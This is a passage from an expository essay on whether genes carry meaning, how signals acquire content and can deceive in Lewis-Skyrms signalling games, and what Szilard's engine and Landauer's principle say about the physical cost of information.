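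The genetic code itself raises a separate doubt about arbitrariness, because it is far from random. Bergstrom and Rosvall (2008), in *The transmission sense of information*, describe it as a one-in-a-million scheme for limiting the harm from errors. For example, the codons CCT, CCC, CCA and CCG all specify proline, so an error in the third base doesn't change the amino acid. Many other errors replace an amino acid with a chemically similar one. This counts against Francis Crick's suggestion that the code is a "frozen accident", which arose by chance and then became too hard to change.

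The genetic code can be arbitrary, as Maynard Smith held, and still be a good code, just as Morse code is. Nothing about the letter E connects it with a single dot. Samuel Morse could give the shortest signals to the most common letters only because any signal could stand for any letter. Bergstrom and Rosvall argue that the adaptor molecules similarly left selection free to find a good code. The genetic code is arbitrary in the sense that chemistry left several options open, even if some were better than others. The freedom may not have been complete, since some pairings probably go back to chemical attractions between amino acids and early forms of RNA.

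Stegmann also argues that the code is arbitrary, but he denies that this gives genes semantic information. He seems right, because having many possible pairings of codons with amino acids helps explain how selection could improve the code, but not why a codon should count as a message.

### Ordering a large pizza

Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths accept that genes code for amino acid sequences, but not for anything beyond them. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, starts with the question of how cells put a protein's amino acids in the right order, which the idea of a code answered. If enzymes did it, something would have to order the amino acids in those enzymes too, which threatened an endless regress. DNA and RNA avoid the regress by acting as templates, and each codon specifies the same amino acid regardless of the codons next to it.

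The genetic code specifies only the order of amino acids in a protein. Godfrey-Smith thinks that genes do not code even for the protein's folded shape, let alone for camouflage or cooperative behaviour. Genes help to cause these traits, but not all of a message's effects are part of its content. For example, if you order an extra-large pizza knowing that it will take longer to arrive, you have not asked for the delay.

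Godfrey-Smith imagined a world with genes made of protein, which Maynard Smith had also discussed. He used it to argue that little in biology beyond protein synthesis depends on coding, since animals there could develop, inherit traits and evolve much as they do now. Bergstrom and Rosvall reply that such a world would lack the freedom to arrange a code so that errors do little harm.

Griffiths adds that the genetic code does not depend on selection for particular effects. The codon CCC codes for proline even in a stretch of useless DNA, and it would still do so if a biotechnologist had inserted it by mistake, intending to get leucine. Maynard Smith's theory therefore does not explain the one kind of coding that nearly everybody accepts. Griffiths suspects that acceptance of the code has made looser talk of signals and master genes seem more credible. He quotes a leaflet advertising a degree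 in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, which moves from codons that make amino acids to a section of DNA with "the instructions to grow a new arm".

This narrow position is easy to defend, but it gives up much of what made genetic information look like meaning. If CCC codes for proline just because it normally leads to proline, the codon itself can't be wrong. A ribosome that adds leucine instead has made an error only by the standard of what ribosomes evolved to do, so calling it an error relies on selection again. Godfrey-Smith concedes that the coding properties of genes are marginal by the standards of philosophical theories of meaning, and allows that a strict philosopher could treat the code as merely a rule about which molecules lead to which.

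### Normal genes and thalidomide

Around 1960, the drug thalidomide caused severe limb defects in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The drug did not cause mutations, and the genes that normally guide limb growth were present and active. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the defects as an inability to use genetic signals that were supposed to control limb development.

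Correlation cannot support the description of genes as instructions. When thalidomide is present, normal human genes are correlated with stunted limbs. Some evolutionary psychologists think the genome contains instructions to develop differently in different surroundings, but as Griffiths observes, nobody says that it contains an instruction to grow rudimentary limbs on exposure to thalidomide. People who talk about genetic instructions therefore mean something that can go unfulfilled. Maynard Smith's account fits this usage, because selection favoured the genes for helping to build working limbs, not for their effects in the presence of the drug.

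However, the thalidomide example does not prove that the genes carried a message about limbs. On the narrow view, the genes coded only for proteins, so if the embryo's cells made those proteins, they carried out the whole message and the failure came later. A broken leg also fails to do what selection favoured, but that does not make it a failure to carry out an instruction to walk. Thalidomide shows that genes can fail to have the effects they evolved to have. Whether this was a failure to carry out a message depends on what, besides a function, makes something a message.

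### Information for a receiver, or from selection

Eva Jablonka answered in 2002 that something carries information if a receiver has an evolved response to it and variations in its form correspond to changes in the receiver. By this definition, DNA sequences, alarm calls, recipes, the length of the day and the look of the sky all carry information, while legs do so only if something has evolved to respond to them.

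Jablonka's account solves Maynard Smith's difficulty with lactose. On her account, lactose carries information for bacteria because they have evolved to respond to it, and sunlight carries information for skin for the same reason. But genes then have no special status, and a black cloud can carry information just as a weather forecast can, so Jablonka gives up the contrast between cloud and forecast that Maynard Smith used to introduce his theory.

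Nicholas Shea kept the contrast in a series of papers that began in 2007, before the general theory of representation that he applied to Swampman. He accepts that many things contribute to development but holds that only inheritance systems can have semantic information as part of their function. A seabird's burrow, for example, keeps the egg at a fairly constant temperature, but burrows did not evolve to make chicks resemble their parents. DNA did evolve to produce that resemblance, and some chemical marks on it probably did too. On this view, selection acts as the sender of a message by filtering the genes in a population, and the developing organism acts as the receiver. The message combines a description with an instruction, so the content of a gene for thick hair is roughly "the environment is cold, grow thick hair".

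Such a gene can go wrong in two ways. If a drug stops the hair from growing, the instruction is not carried out. If the climate has warmed since selection favoured the gene, the description is false, even in an animal that grows thick hair. A false description of this kind is misrepresentation in the ordinary sense, which Maynard Smith's account of genes as instructions did not cover.

However, it is hard to find anything that reads these messages. A ribosome is an identifiable mechanism that responds to RNA one codon at a time. Nothing in an embryo responds in this way to a description of a whole limb, or checks that the left limbs match the right ones. Development is reliable because of many local interactions, without central control.

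In 2016 Griffiths raised another problem, a small-scale version of Swampman. Suppose one animal inherits a gene from a long line of ancestors and another gets an identical gene through a new mutation. The two genes contribute to development in the same way, but only the inherited one has the history that Shea's account requires. Genetic information of this kind therefore cannot explain how an embryo develops. Shea intends it to explain how complex adaptations arise over many generations. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that a gene's content has no causal role in the body of any particular animal.

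### Recognising a channel by its design

Bergstrom and Rosvall think that genetic transmission runs from parents to offspring, and that philosophers have mistakenly looked for it in the step from genes to a body, which is only decoding. In their view, an object conveys information if its function is to reduce the uncertainty of an agent that observes it, through the order of the object's parts. It does not matter whether the message travels through space or time. Engineers, for example, use the same error-correcting codes to send pictures from deep space and to store music on a compact disc.

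On this definition, DNA looks as if it evolved for storage and transmission. It packs long sequences into a small space, places no limit on their length or order, and is stable and easy to copy. A laboratory can produce millions of copies by heating and cooling a sample with a few enzymes and raw materials. Bergstrom and Rosvall compare this to putting a hard drive in a water bath and taking out millions of identical ones.

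They argue that we can recognise and measure a channel without knowing what any of its messages mean. In a 1997 experiment, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues showed flies a moving pattern and recorded the impulses of a single visual neuron. They measured how much the impulses varied overall, then subtracted how much they varied between repetitions of the same pattern. The difference, about 80 bits per second, is the mutual information between the pattern and the impulses. This is roughly seven times the rate of a skilled typist. The team did not need to know which aspects of the movement the impulses represented, or how.

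This approach also at least partly answers the parity thesis. Parents do not pass on the surrounding temperature, so it carries no information in this sense. Methylation patterns do carry information, because transmission appears to be their main function. Cell membranes are a doubtful case. Offspring inherit them, but membranes have other functions and little room for variation. The observer does not choose the source, since selection acts on what parents pass on.

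Bergstrom and Rosvall try to recover a direction from Shannon's mathematics too. Suppose that Peter makes an observation $X$ of some state of the world $W$ and sends Paul a signal $Y$ that depends only on $X$. A theorem known as the data processing inequality then guarantees that

$$I(W;X) \ge I(W;Y),$$

so Paul's signal cannot carry more information about the world than Peter's observation did. But the theorem works just as well from the other end. It also guarantees that $I(X;Y) \ge I(W;Y)$, so the world cannot carry more information about Paul's signal than Peter's observation does. The direction comes from the fact that Peter and Paul care about the world and not about the signal. In genetics it has to come from the word "function" in the definition, and so from selection.

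The definition also needs an agent to receive the message. An animal's egg might be the receiver, since it has an elaborate structure before its own genes become active. But when a bacterium divides, it is not obvious that a daughter cell exists before the genetic message it is supposed to receive.

The accounts disagree about what carries information as well as about what a gene's content is:

| Account | Methylation pattern | Length of the day | Content of a gene |
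|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard Smith's | Yes, if Griffiths is right | No | An instruction for the effects that selection favoured |
| Coding for proteins only | No | No | An amino acid sequence |
| Jablonka's | Yes | Yes | Depends on the receiver's evolved response |
| Shea's | Probably | No | A description of the environment and a trait to grow |
| Transmission sense | Yes | No | Left open |

The transmission sense is the most convincing explanation of why biologists speak of DNA as storing and transmitting information. But Bergstrom and Rosvall deliberately leave the content of genes unexplained. They write that everything semantic belongs in the codebook, which is of little interest to an information theorist.

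### A useful fiction

Arnon Levy argued in 2011 that biologists need not choose among such theories, because their talk of information is a metaphor, though one so familiar that people barely notice it. Calling hormones messages, for example, draws attention to the fact that they are small and stable, take little energy to make, and have specific effects far from where they started. But Levy thinks there is no literal answer to whether prolactin reports a pregnancy or instructs the breasts to prepare for one. He also finds no genuine sender of genetic information.

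The prolactin question is a weaker argument than it looks. A single signal could do both jobs, as genes do on Shea's account, and a signal with indefinite content still has content. The lack of a sender and reader is better evidence for Levy's view. His case is strongest against claims that genes describe whole limbs or kinds of behaviour, and weakest against claims that ribosomes read codons.

In his 2024 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Marc Artiga describes calls to abandon informational language in genetics as marginal. Everyone accepts that genes carry Shannon information, but it remains contested whether a richer kind gives them a privileged role. Artiga also notes a trend towards accounts that combine functions with correlations. Some philosophers now want to narrow the content that selection can give a gene. Koiv, for example, argued in 2020 that central claims of teleosemantic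 theories are incompatible with genes carrying information about the traits of whole organisms.

Steinar Thorvaldsen, Peter Øhrstrøm and Ola Hössjer are more confident. In a paper discussed in The Occasional Informationist's *A truly inherent property* (2024), they call information "a major notion of present biology" and argue that findings in bioinformatics leave little support for treating it as a metaphor. Those findings show how much depends on the sequence of DNA, but defenders of the narrow view never denied that. In an interview for Closer To Truth's *What is biological information*, Godfrey-Smith applies talk of codes to the step from DNA to protein. For other biological processes, he recommends asking whether they involve anything like reading or an alphabet.

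## How signals acquire meaning in a simple game

The dispute about genes was partly about whether anything sends or reads a genetic message. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis started with a sender and a receiver and asked how the signals between them could acquire meaning.

In the simplest version of his game, the world is in one of two equally likely states, say rain or sunshine. The sender sees the weather and sends signal A or B. The receiver sees only the signal, and either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act fits the weather and 0 if it doesn't, so they want the same thing.

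The players can succeed every time in two ways. The sender can use A for rain and B for sunshine while the receiver takes an umbrella on seeing A, or both can swap A and B. Lewis called each arrangement a signalling system. Both work equally well, just as both wirings of the fire alarm had the same mutual information.

Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally and know each other's situation. But such players already have beliefs, which are about something. In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) replaced rational choice with trial and error or natural selection, so that the model could also apply to bacteria.

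### Learning with urns, and evolving

In a simple model of trial-and-error learning, the sender has one urn for rain and another for sunshine, each starting with a ball marked A and a ball marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, each starting with one ball for each act. In every round, each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If the act fits the weather, each player adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn; otherwise, they add nothing.

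Suppose that in the first round it rains, the sender happens to send A and the receiver happens to take an umbrella. The next time it rains, the chance of success is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{11}{18},$$

up from 1/2. The sender's urn for sunshine hasn't changed, but B now works better there than A does. The receiver leaves the umbrella at home half the time after B and only a third of the time after A. An early accident with A in the rain therefore makes it likelier that B will become the signal for sunshine.

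Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that this process reaches a signalling system with probability 1. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014) that such learners need to notice only their own payoffs, and may not even know that another player exists.

Natural selection can do the same work. Imagine a large population of senders and another of receivers, who inherit their strategies. In the standard model, the share $p$ of a strategy changes at the rate

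$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(U - \bar{U}),$$

where $U$ is the strategy's average payoff and $\bar{U}$ is the average for its population. If 60% of senders use A for rain and the rest use B for it, receivers who treat A as rain succeed 60% of the time, and receivers who do the opposite succeed 40% of the time. Receivers who treat A as rain become more common, which in turn favours the senders who use it that way. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mixture ends in a signalling system, even if it includes senders who always send the same signal and receivers who ignore what they see.

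### When populations get stuck

In 1996 Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". He withdrew the claim in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a later chapter of *Signals*, because the result depends on there being two equally probable states.

Suppose one state occurs 90% of the time. Receivers who always do the act that fits that state succeed 90% of the time without any information. If half the senders always send A and the other half always send B, a newcomer who responds to the signals succeeds only 50% of the time, so selection removes the newcomer. The population can stay in this pooling equilibrium, in which the signals carry no information. This outcome becomes more likely as the probabilities become more unequal, but the players also lose less by it.

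A little mutation often frees the population. If senders and receivers mutate at the same low rate, signalling always evolves as long as the commoner state has a probability below about 0.79. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, it evolves whatever the probabilities. Huttegger and colleagues count equal mutation rates as sufficient without giving this limit, but the limit is real. For low rates, pooling is unstable only if the receivers' rate divided by the senders' rate is greater than

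$$\frac{4q^2}{1+q^2},$$

where $q$ is the difference between the probabilities of the two states. This expression equals 1 when the commoner state has a probability of 0.789. High stakes can also help. Predators may be rare, but an animal that ignores signs of them does badly.

With three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, populations can get stuck in a partial pooling equilibrium. The sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and divides state 3 between signals 2 and 3. The receiver responds to signal 1 sometimes with act 1 and sometimes with act 2. They succeed two thirds of the time, and newcomers with a perfect system do worse because they mostly interact with the existing population. In Kevin Zollman's simulations, 4.7% of populations ended in such an equilibrium and the rest reached a signalling system. When the simulations included mutation at rates of 0.1%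 or 1%, every population reached something close to a signalling system. But Huttegger and colleagues report that urn learners in larger games have some chance of settling permanently on two signals for one state and one signal for two others.

### A list instead of a number

Skyrms describes what a signal has come to mean by listing how much it changes the log probability of each state, as Isaac later did for smoke. The quantity of information in the signal is the average of these changes, weighted by each state's probability after the signal arrives. The results for signal A in the umbrella game are as follows.

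| How the sender uses A | Content (rain, sunshine) | Quantity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time in either weather | ⟨0, 0⟩ | 0 |
| 90% of the time in rain, 10% in sunshine | ⟨0.85, −2.32⟩ | 0.53 |
| Always in rain, never in sunshine | ⟨1, −∞⟩ | 1 |
| Never in rain, always in sunshine | ⟨−∞, 1⟩ | 1 |

The two signalling systems have the same quantity of information but opposite content. An entry of −∞ means the signal rules out that state. When a signal's list contains such entries, Skyrms says the signal has propositional content, the kind a sentence has. That content is that one of the remaining states is the case. In the three-state partial pooling equilibrium, signal 1 means "state 1 or state 2".

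Signals also carry information about what the receiver will do, which Skyrms measures in the same way. Both quantities can be at their maximum even when the players always fail. For instance, A might reliably indicate rain while the receiver always responds to A by leaving the umbrella at home. Skyrms says the players have then not successfully transmitted the information, because the receiver does not act as someone who had seen the rain would. This test does not refer to intentions, but it does refer to acts and payoffs, which the list of probabilities leaves out.

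### Can a signal lie?

Jonathan Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, showed that Skyrms's propositional content can never be false. A false signal rules out the actual state, but on Skyrms's account a signal rules out a state only if senders never send it in that state. For example, vervet monkeys occasionally give their leopard alarm call when they see a cheetah. The call can therefore mean nothing more specific than "leopard or cheetah", which is true in both cases. The frog's signal raised the same difficulty for Dretske.

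A signal can still mislead in Skyrms's account. He calls it misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain or lowers the probability of the one that does. If a sender who uses A for rain 90% of the time sends it when the sun is shining, the signal lowers the probability of sunshine from 0.5 to 0.1. Skyrms calls it deception when senders systematically send misinformation that benefits them at the receiver's expense.

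This definition seems too broad. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis add a story to one of Skyrms's own examples. In the story, females of three equally common types signal to males, who choose where to mate. Each cell gives the female's payoff and then the male's.

| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
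| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and males respond by going to the beach. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if the male knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Skyrms therefore counts this as deception, and he used the example against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. But the signal amounts to "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true, so the females are withholding information rather than lying. Males average 8.7 with the signals, and without them could average at most 6.7, by always choosing the water.

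Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, offer a better example of deception. Males always gain by mating, but females gain only if the male is of high quality:

| | Mate | Don't mate |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality male | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low-quality male | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sending a display signal lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. Suppose that a third of the males are of high quality. In one equilibrium, all of these males and half of the others display, and females accept half of the males that display. A displaying male is then equally likely to be of either quality, so Skyrms's list for the display is ⟨0.58, −0.42⟩. The display rules out neither quality, so it has no propositional content, true or false. Yet biologists naturally say that the low-quality males that display are lying.

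### Adding acts and payoffs

Birch proposes that a signal means what it would indicate if the population were at the nearest equilibrium with a separate signal for each state. In the mating game, raising the cost of the display to 1 for low-quality males would make such an equilibrium possible, with only high-quality males displaying. The display therefore means "high quality" and is false when a low-quality male sends it. Birch prefers this to explaining error as a failure of function, because a lying animal may be functioning well.

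Shea and colleagues instead define a second kind of content, which they call functional content. It applies only when some process of selection keeps the signalling going, and it depends on which states make the receiver's response pay. They compare each player's payoff with what that player would get if the receiver had no signals to go on. When the two players benefit equally, the share of a state $S_i$ in the content of a signal $M$ is proportional to

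$$P(S_i|M) \times (\text{payoff in } S_i - \text{payoff without signals}),$$

and it is zero if either player fails to gain. Without signals, the females would refuse every male and everyone would get 1. When a high-quality male displays, the female averages 1.5, but when a low-quality male does, she averages 0.5. Only high-quality males help keep the females responding, so the display means "high quality". A low-quality male who displays sends a false signal, which becomes deception if the female accepts him and remains attempted deception if she refuses.

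This is close to Millikan's theory, but it is based on what maintains a signal now, not on what first established it. Godfrey-Smith had argued for that revision in 2012, and it makes sense because a signal's meaning can change.

The definition also gives odd results in another of their examples, where a sender with two signals has to cover three equally likely states. The best arrangement uses one signal for both state 1 and state 2, and the response to it has a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The players could average 4 without any signals, so state 2 adds nothing to the signal's content, and the signal means "state 1". The signal is therefore false half the time, although the players have identical interests and are doing as well as two signals allow. Shea and colleagues treat their mating game as the first of their examples with false content, but by their own definition this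 one has it too. "State 1 or state 2", the content given by Skyrms's list, seems more sensible.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, accept that a signal's content can differ from the information it carries. They propose identifying the content by what the signal indicates when sender and receiver have common interests. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. The flash still means "I am a *Photinus* female, ready to mate", because that is what it indicates when both parties benefit. This also explains why birds that give false alarms to steal food count as liars.

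They also have a good objection to Birch. Suppose that in the three-state partial pooling equilibrium, the sender responds to state 3 by sending signal 3 slightly more often than signal 2. The nearest perfect system might be one that uses signal 2 for state 2. Birch would then have to say that signal 2 means state 2, although the sender never sends it in that state.

To show how lying could arise, Skyrms and Barrett had urn learners acquire one signal for a predator and another for no predator. They then let the sender learn when to send the predator signal in place of the other, and rewarded it if a false alarm scared the receiver away from food. The model is based on capuchin monkeys, which give false alarms to take bananas from dominant members of their group. The simulated sender typically learned to lie when it was safe and to signal honestly otherwise. But if chances to lie made up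 much more than a quarter of rounds, the signals eventually lost their meaning. This result seems to conflict with Skyrms and Barrett's remark that "wolf" would keep its meaning even if false cries became more common than in the fable.

Skyrms's original list still describes well what an observer can learn from a signal, whether or not the population has reached equilibrium. To allow for lies, however, Skyrms and Barrett rely on common interests, which are facts about payoffs. They and their critics now disagree mainly about how payoffs determine a signal's content.

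### Where the rewards come from

The account needs few physical ingredients. *Communication and Representation* (2020) describes the model as a causal flow from state to sign to act. The sender makes signals correlate with states, the receiver's acts depend on those signals, and some process makes successful rules more common.

In the evolutionary version, a payoff is a difference in how many offspring a strategy leaves, so "success" and "reward" don't require anyone to want the offspring. In the urn version, a reward is the addition of a ball, and the fitting act is whichever one leads to that. If the players added balls whenever the receiver got wet or carried an umbrella in the sun, the same process would produce a signalling system for doing so. Natural selection can explain why food is rewarding for an animal, but whoever wrote the rules for the urns decided what counts as success, and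 nothing happens to the urns if they fail.

The modeller also decides what counts as a state. If leopards and cheetahs are separate states, the vervets use one call for both, and that call may be false when the animal is a cheetah. If "large cat" is a single state, the same call is accurate. Birch calls this the partition problem and leaves it unsolved. He considers treating two situations as the same state if every act has the same payoff in both. But in nature, payoffs depend on such fine details of the surroundings that few populations would then come close to having a separate signal for each state.

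## What a bit costs in a one-molecule engine

In the umbrella game, whoever wrote the rules for the urns decided what counted as success. Physics provides a measure that nobody has to choose. A machine can use a correlation to lift a weight, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much work it can get from a given correlation.

Shannon information is already physical in a basic sense, which Rovelli (2013) describes in *Relative information at the foundation of physics*. One system has information about another if a physical constraint, perhaps left by an earlier interaction, rules out some combinations of their states, whether or not anyone observes them.

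### Lifting a weight with one molecule

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined an engine that runs on a single gas molecule in a box, with surroundings at a constant temperature. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The engine slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule in one half.
2. A detector finds out which half, and a memory stores the answer, which is 1 bit.
3. The engine connects the partition to a weight, with the pulleys arranged so that the weight rises as the partition moves towards the empty half.
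4. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and pushes it to the end of the box. Heat from the surroundings replaces the energy that the molecule gives up.
5. The engine removes the partition, and the molecule has the whole box to itself again.

In a volume $v$, one molecule exerts a pressure of $kT/v$, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If the box has volume $V$ and the partition moves slowly, the work is

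$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT \ln 2 .$$

At room temperature (300 K) this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

If the detector is wrong 10% of the time, like the fire alarm, the engine should no longer push the partition all the way, because that would crush a molecule in the half that is supposed to be empty. It gains the most on average by stopping when that half has shrunk to a tenth of the box. If the record is right, the molecule has expanded from half the box to nine tenths, and the engine gains 0.85 times $kT \ln 2$. If the record is wrong, the engine has squeezed the molecule from half the box into a tenth, and it loses 2.32 times $kT \ln 2$. Isaac's method gave the same two scores to a ring when there was a fire and when there was none. Weighted by how often each case occurs, they average 0.53, which is the mutual information in bits. Still (2017), in *Thermodynamic cost and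 benefit of data representations*, proves the general rule that an engine at a fixed temperature can extract at most $kT \ln 2$ for each bit its memory holds about what it can exploit.

Mutual information therefore has a value in joules. As with the rewired alarm, a detector that was always wrong would let the engine extract as much work as a perfect one if somebody reversed the pulleys.

### Landauer's principle and Maxwell's demon

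Szilard's engine seems to turn heat from its surroundings into work, cycle after cycle, without changing anything else. This would violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system cannot fall on average. In physics, entropy is roughly the uncertainty about a system's microscopic state, multiplied by a constant. The puzzle goes back to James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a tiny creature guarding a trapdoor between two chambers of gas. This "demon" could let fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, creating a temperature difference that could run an engine.

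The modern answer is that resetting the engine's memory requires at least as much work as the engine gains. Most readers took Szilard to have answered that measuring the molecule's position does. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, who worked on the physics of computers, considered operations that merge several logical states into one, such as resetting a memory to 0 whatever it held before. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit, or $k \ln 2$ in physical units, and after the reset it has none. Landauer's principle is that the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, which usually means that they receive at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat.

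*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett 2011) restates the argument that Charles Bennett used against the demon in the 1980s. Measurement need not, in principle, dissipate any energy. The memory starts in a standard state and moves to "left" or "right" to match the molecule, so no states merge and the step could run backwards. But when the partition reaches the end of the box, the memory still holds "left" or "right", which no longer matches the molecule's position. The engine has to reset the memory before the next cycle, and this takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of work, which is all the work the engine gained.

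The philosophers John Earman and John Norton described a demon meant to avoid the heat released by erasure, because it never performs a general erasure. It runs one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and each routine ends by returning to the first instruction. Bennett replied that this return takes two different states to the same next step, so the demon must release heat there.

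### Measuring the heat

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the first direct test, from 2012, in detail. The memory was a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, which gave the bead two places to settle, left for 0 and right for 1. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser so that the bead could hop between the spots in about 10 seconds instead of 50 minutes. They then pushed the bead to the left by moving the water, and turned the laser up again. They used the bead's path to calculate the heat released.

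Slower erasures released less heat on average, and the trend pointed to 0.72 $kT$ for an infinitely slow one, compared with Landauer's limit of 0.69 $kT$. The limit applies only to the average. Some runs released less heat than that, and a few absorbed heat, because random knocks from water molecules helped push the bead. One weakness was that the bead sometimes ended up on the wrong side, and the team's main figures left those runs out.

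Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem. Their camera tracked a fluorescent particle while a computer applied electric forces that imitated two wells with a high barrier between them. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 $kT$ of work in the slow limit. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to one side, so it could still end up in either well. This took only 0.05 ± 0.03 $kT$. The control is the most convincing part of the test because it connects the work with merging two states into one, not with moving the barrier.

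*Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that such experiments count only the energy exchanged with the particle and omit the work of reshaping the wells, which it estimates at several $kT$ or more. Jun and colleagues also deliberately left out the energy used by the camera and computer, which they considered irrelevant to the principle. Their result is therefore good evidence about the heat a memory must release, but not about the energy a real device uses. They noted that switching in the computers of the time took about 1,000 $kT$.

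### Is the principle about information?

Norton still rejects the usual information-based account. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton 2025) accepts that erasing either of two equal-sized states creates at least $k \ln 2$ of entropy, if a single procedure must work for both and leave no trace of which it was. But the paper derives this from the mechanics of merging states, and calls the talk of information "an unproductive distraction". The two accounts make different predictions when one value of the bit is more likely than the other. For a bit that is 0 nine times out of ten, the information-based formula lowers the minimum heat to 0.47 times $kT \ln 2$, while on Norton's analysis it stays at $kT \ln 2$. An experimenter could in principle reach the lower figure by tilting the wells to match the odds before lowering the barrier. But the heat released would then depend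 on the bit's original value, which Norton's strict notion of erasure excludes.

Norton also argues that reliable erasure creates much more entropy than $k \ln 2$ per bit, because molecular processes can run backwards. If an erasure creates only $k \ln 2$, the memory is only twice as likely to be in the reset state at any later moment as to have slipped back. Odds of 20 to 1 require $k \ln 20$, more than four times as much.

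Whether the principle explains the demon's failure is a separate question. Earman and Norton pointed out that if the demon obeys the second law, nobody needs Landauer's principle to explain why it fails, and if it doesn't, the principle has no basis. Bennett grants that this objection has some merit, and defends the principle mainly as a way to show people where entropy is produced. The experiments support only the claim that erasure produces entropy, which *Coarse-grained entropy balance of the Szilard engine* (2025) accordingly separates from the claim that this resolves the paradox.

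### One price for useful, useless and false bits

Landauer's principle ties information to a minimum release of heat whichever side is right, but it isn't a theory of meaning. Suppose there are three identical memories, each equally likely to hold 0 or 1. One correctly records which half of the box the molecule is in. Another records a coin toss that will never matter to anyone. The third is connected to a faulty detector and is always wrong. Resetting any of them by itself releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat. This limit depends on how many states merge and not on what they are about, and the bead's position in the experiments was not about anything.

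Resetting a memory can take less energy if a second record is available. Bennett explains that if two memories are known to match, a machine can use one to reset the other without merging any states, which in principle takes no energy. This works equally well if the two memories are known to be opposites, so the saving depends on whether the records are correlated, not on whether they are true.

A false record makes Szilard's engine lose work in step 4. The pulleys are a consumer in the philosophers' sense, and they give the record something like content that can be wrong. But an engineer arranged the pulleys and wanted the weight lifted, so the engine itself has no more at stake than the sprinkler had.

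The engineer's choice of partition also determines which information is relevant. In an example from Still, the detector reports whether the molecule is in the left, middle or right third of the box. Storing the report takes at least $kT \ln 3$ of work, or 1.10 $kT$. If the partition is in the centre, a report of "middle" doesn't help, so the engine can recover at most two thirds of $kT \ln 2$, or 0.46 $kT$, and wastes the rest of the work spent on storage. *The physical observer in a Szilard engine with uncertainty* (2023) examines observers whose data sometimes leave the molecule's side unclear. Some of the most efficient memories store "left" or "right" at random when a reading is unclear, which avoids using energy to store useless detail.

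### Memory that does not predict

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes kinds of correlation in a way that does not depend on an engineer's purpose. The paper covers any system that stays in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$ and responds to a changing signal, as a molecule in a cell might respond to its chemical environment. The signal and the system change in alternating steps. First the signal changes while the system stays as it is, which does work on the system. Then the system adjusts and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

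Let $s_t$ be the system's state and $x_t$ the signal. The system's memory is $I(s_t;x_t)$, its mutual information with the present signal. Its predictive power is $I(s_t;x_{t+1})$, its mutual information with the next one. With both in bits, the average work wasted while the signal changes is

$$W_{\text{wasted}} = kT \ln 2\,\big[\,I(s_t;x_t) - I(s_t;x_{t+1})\,\big].$$

Still and colleagues call the difference in brackets "nostalgia". The proof uses free energy, the part of a system's energy that is available for work. On average, it equals the system's energy minus $kT \ln 2$ times $H(s|x)$, the uncertainty about the system's state given the signal. The state stays fixed while the signal changes, so the system's energy rises by exactly the work done on it. But the uncertainty about the state is now conditional on the new signal, and it rises by the amount of the nostalgia. The free energy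 therefore rises by less than the work done, and the shortfall is lost.

Suppose that a signal has two equally likely values and that the system's state matches the present one 90% of the time. The waste depends on how often the signal flips:

| Chance of a flip at each step | Memory (bits) | Predictive power (bits) | Wasted work (in units of $kT \ln 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
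| 10% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

At 50%, the present signal reveals nothing about the next, so the memory is idle and loses all its value. The memory's mutual information with the present signal is the same in all four rows, so the result shows a physical difference between predictive and idle correlation. As with the rewired alarm, the state in the last row is wrong 90% of the time if read as a forecast of "no change", but it still counts as equally predictive to the state in the first row.

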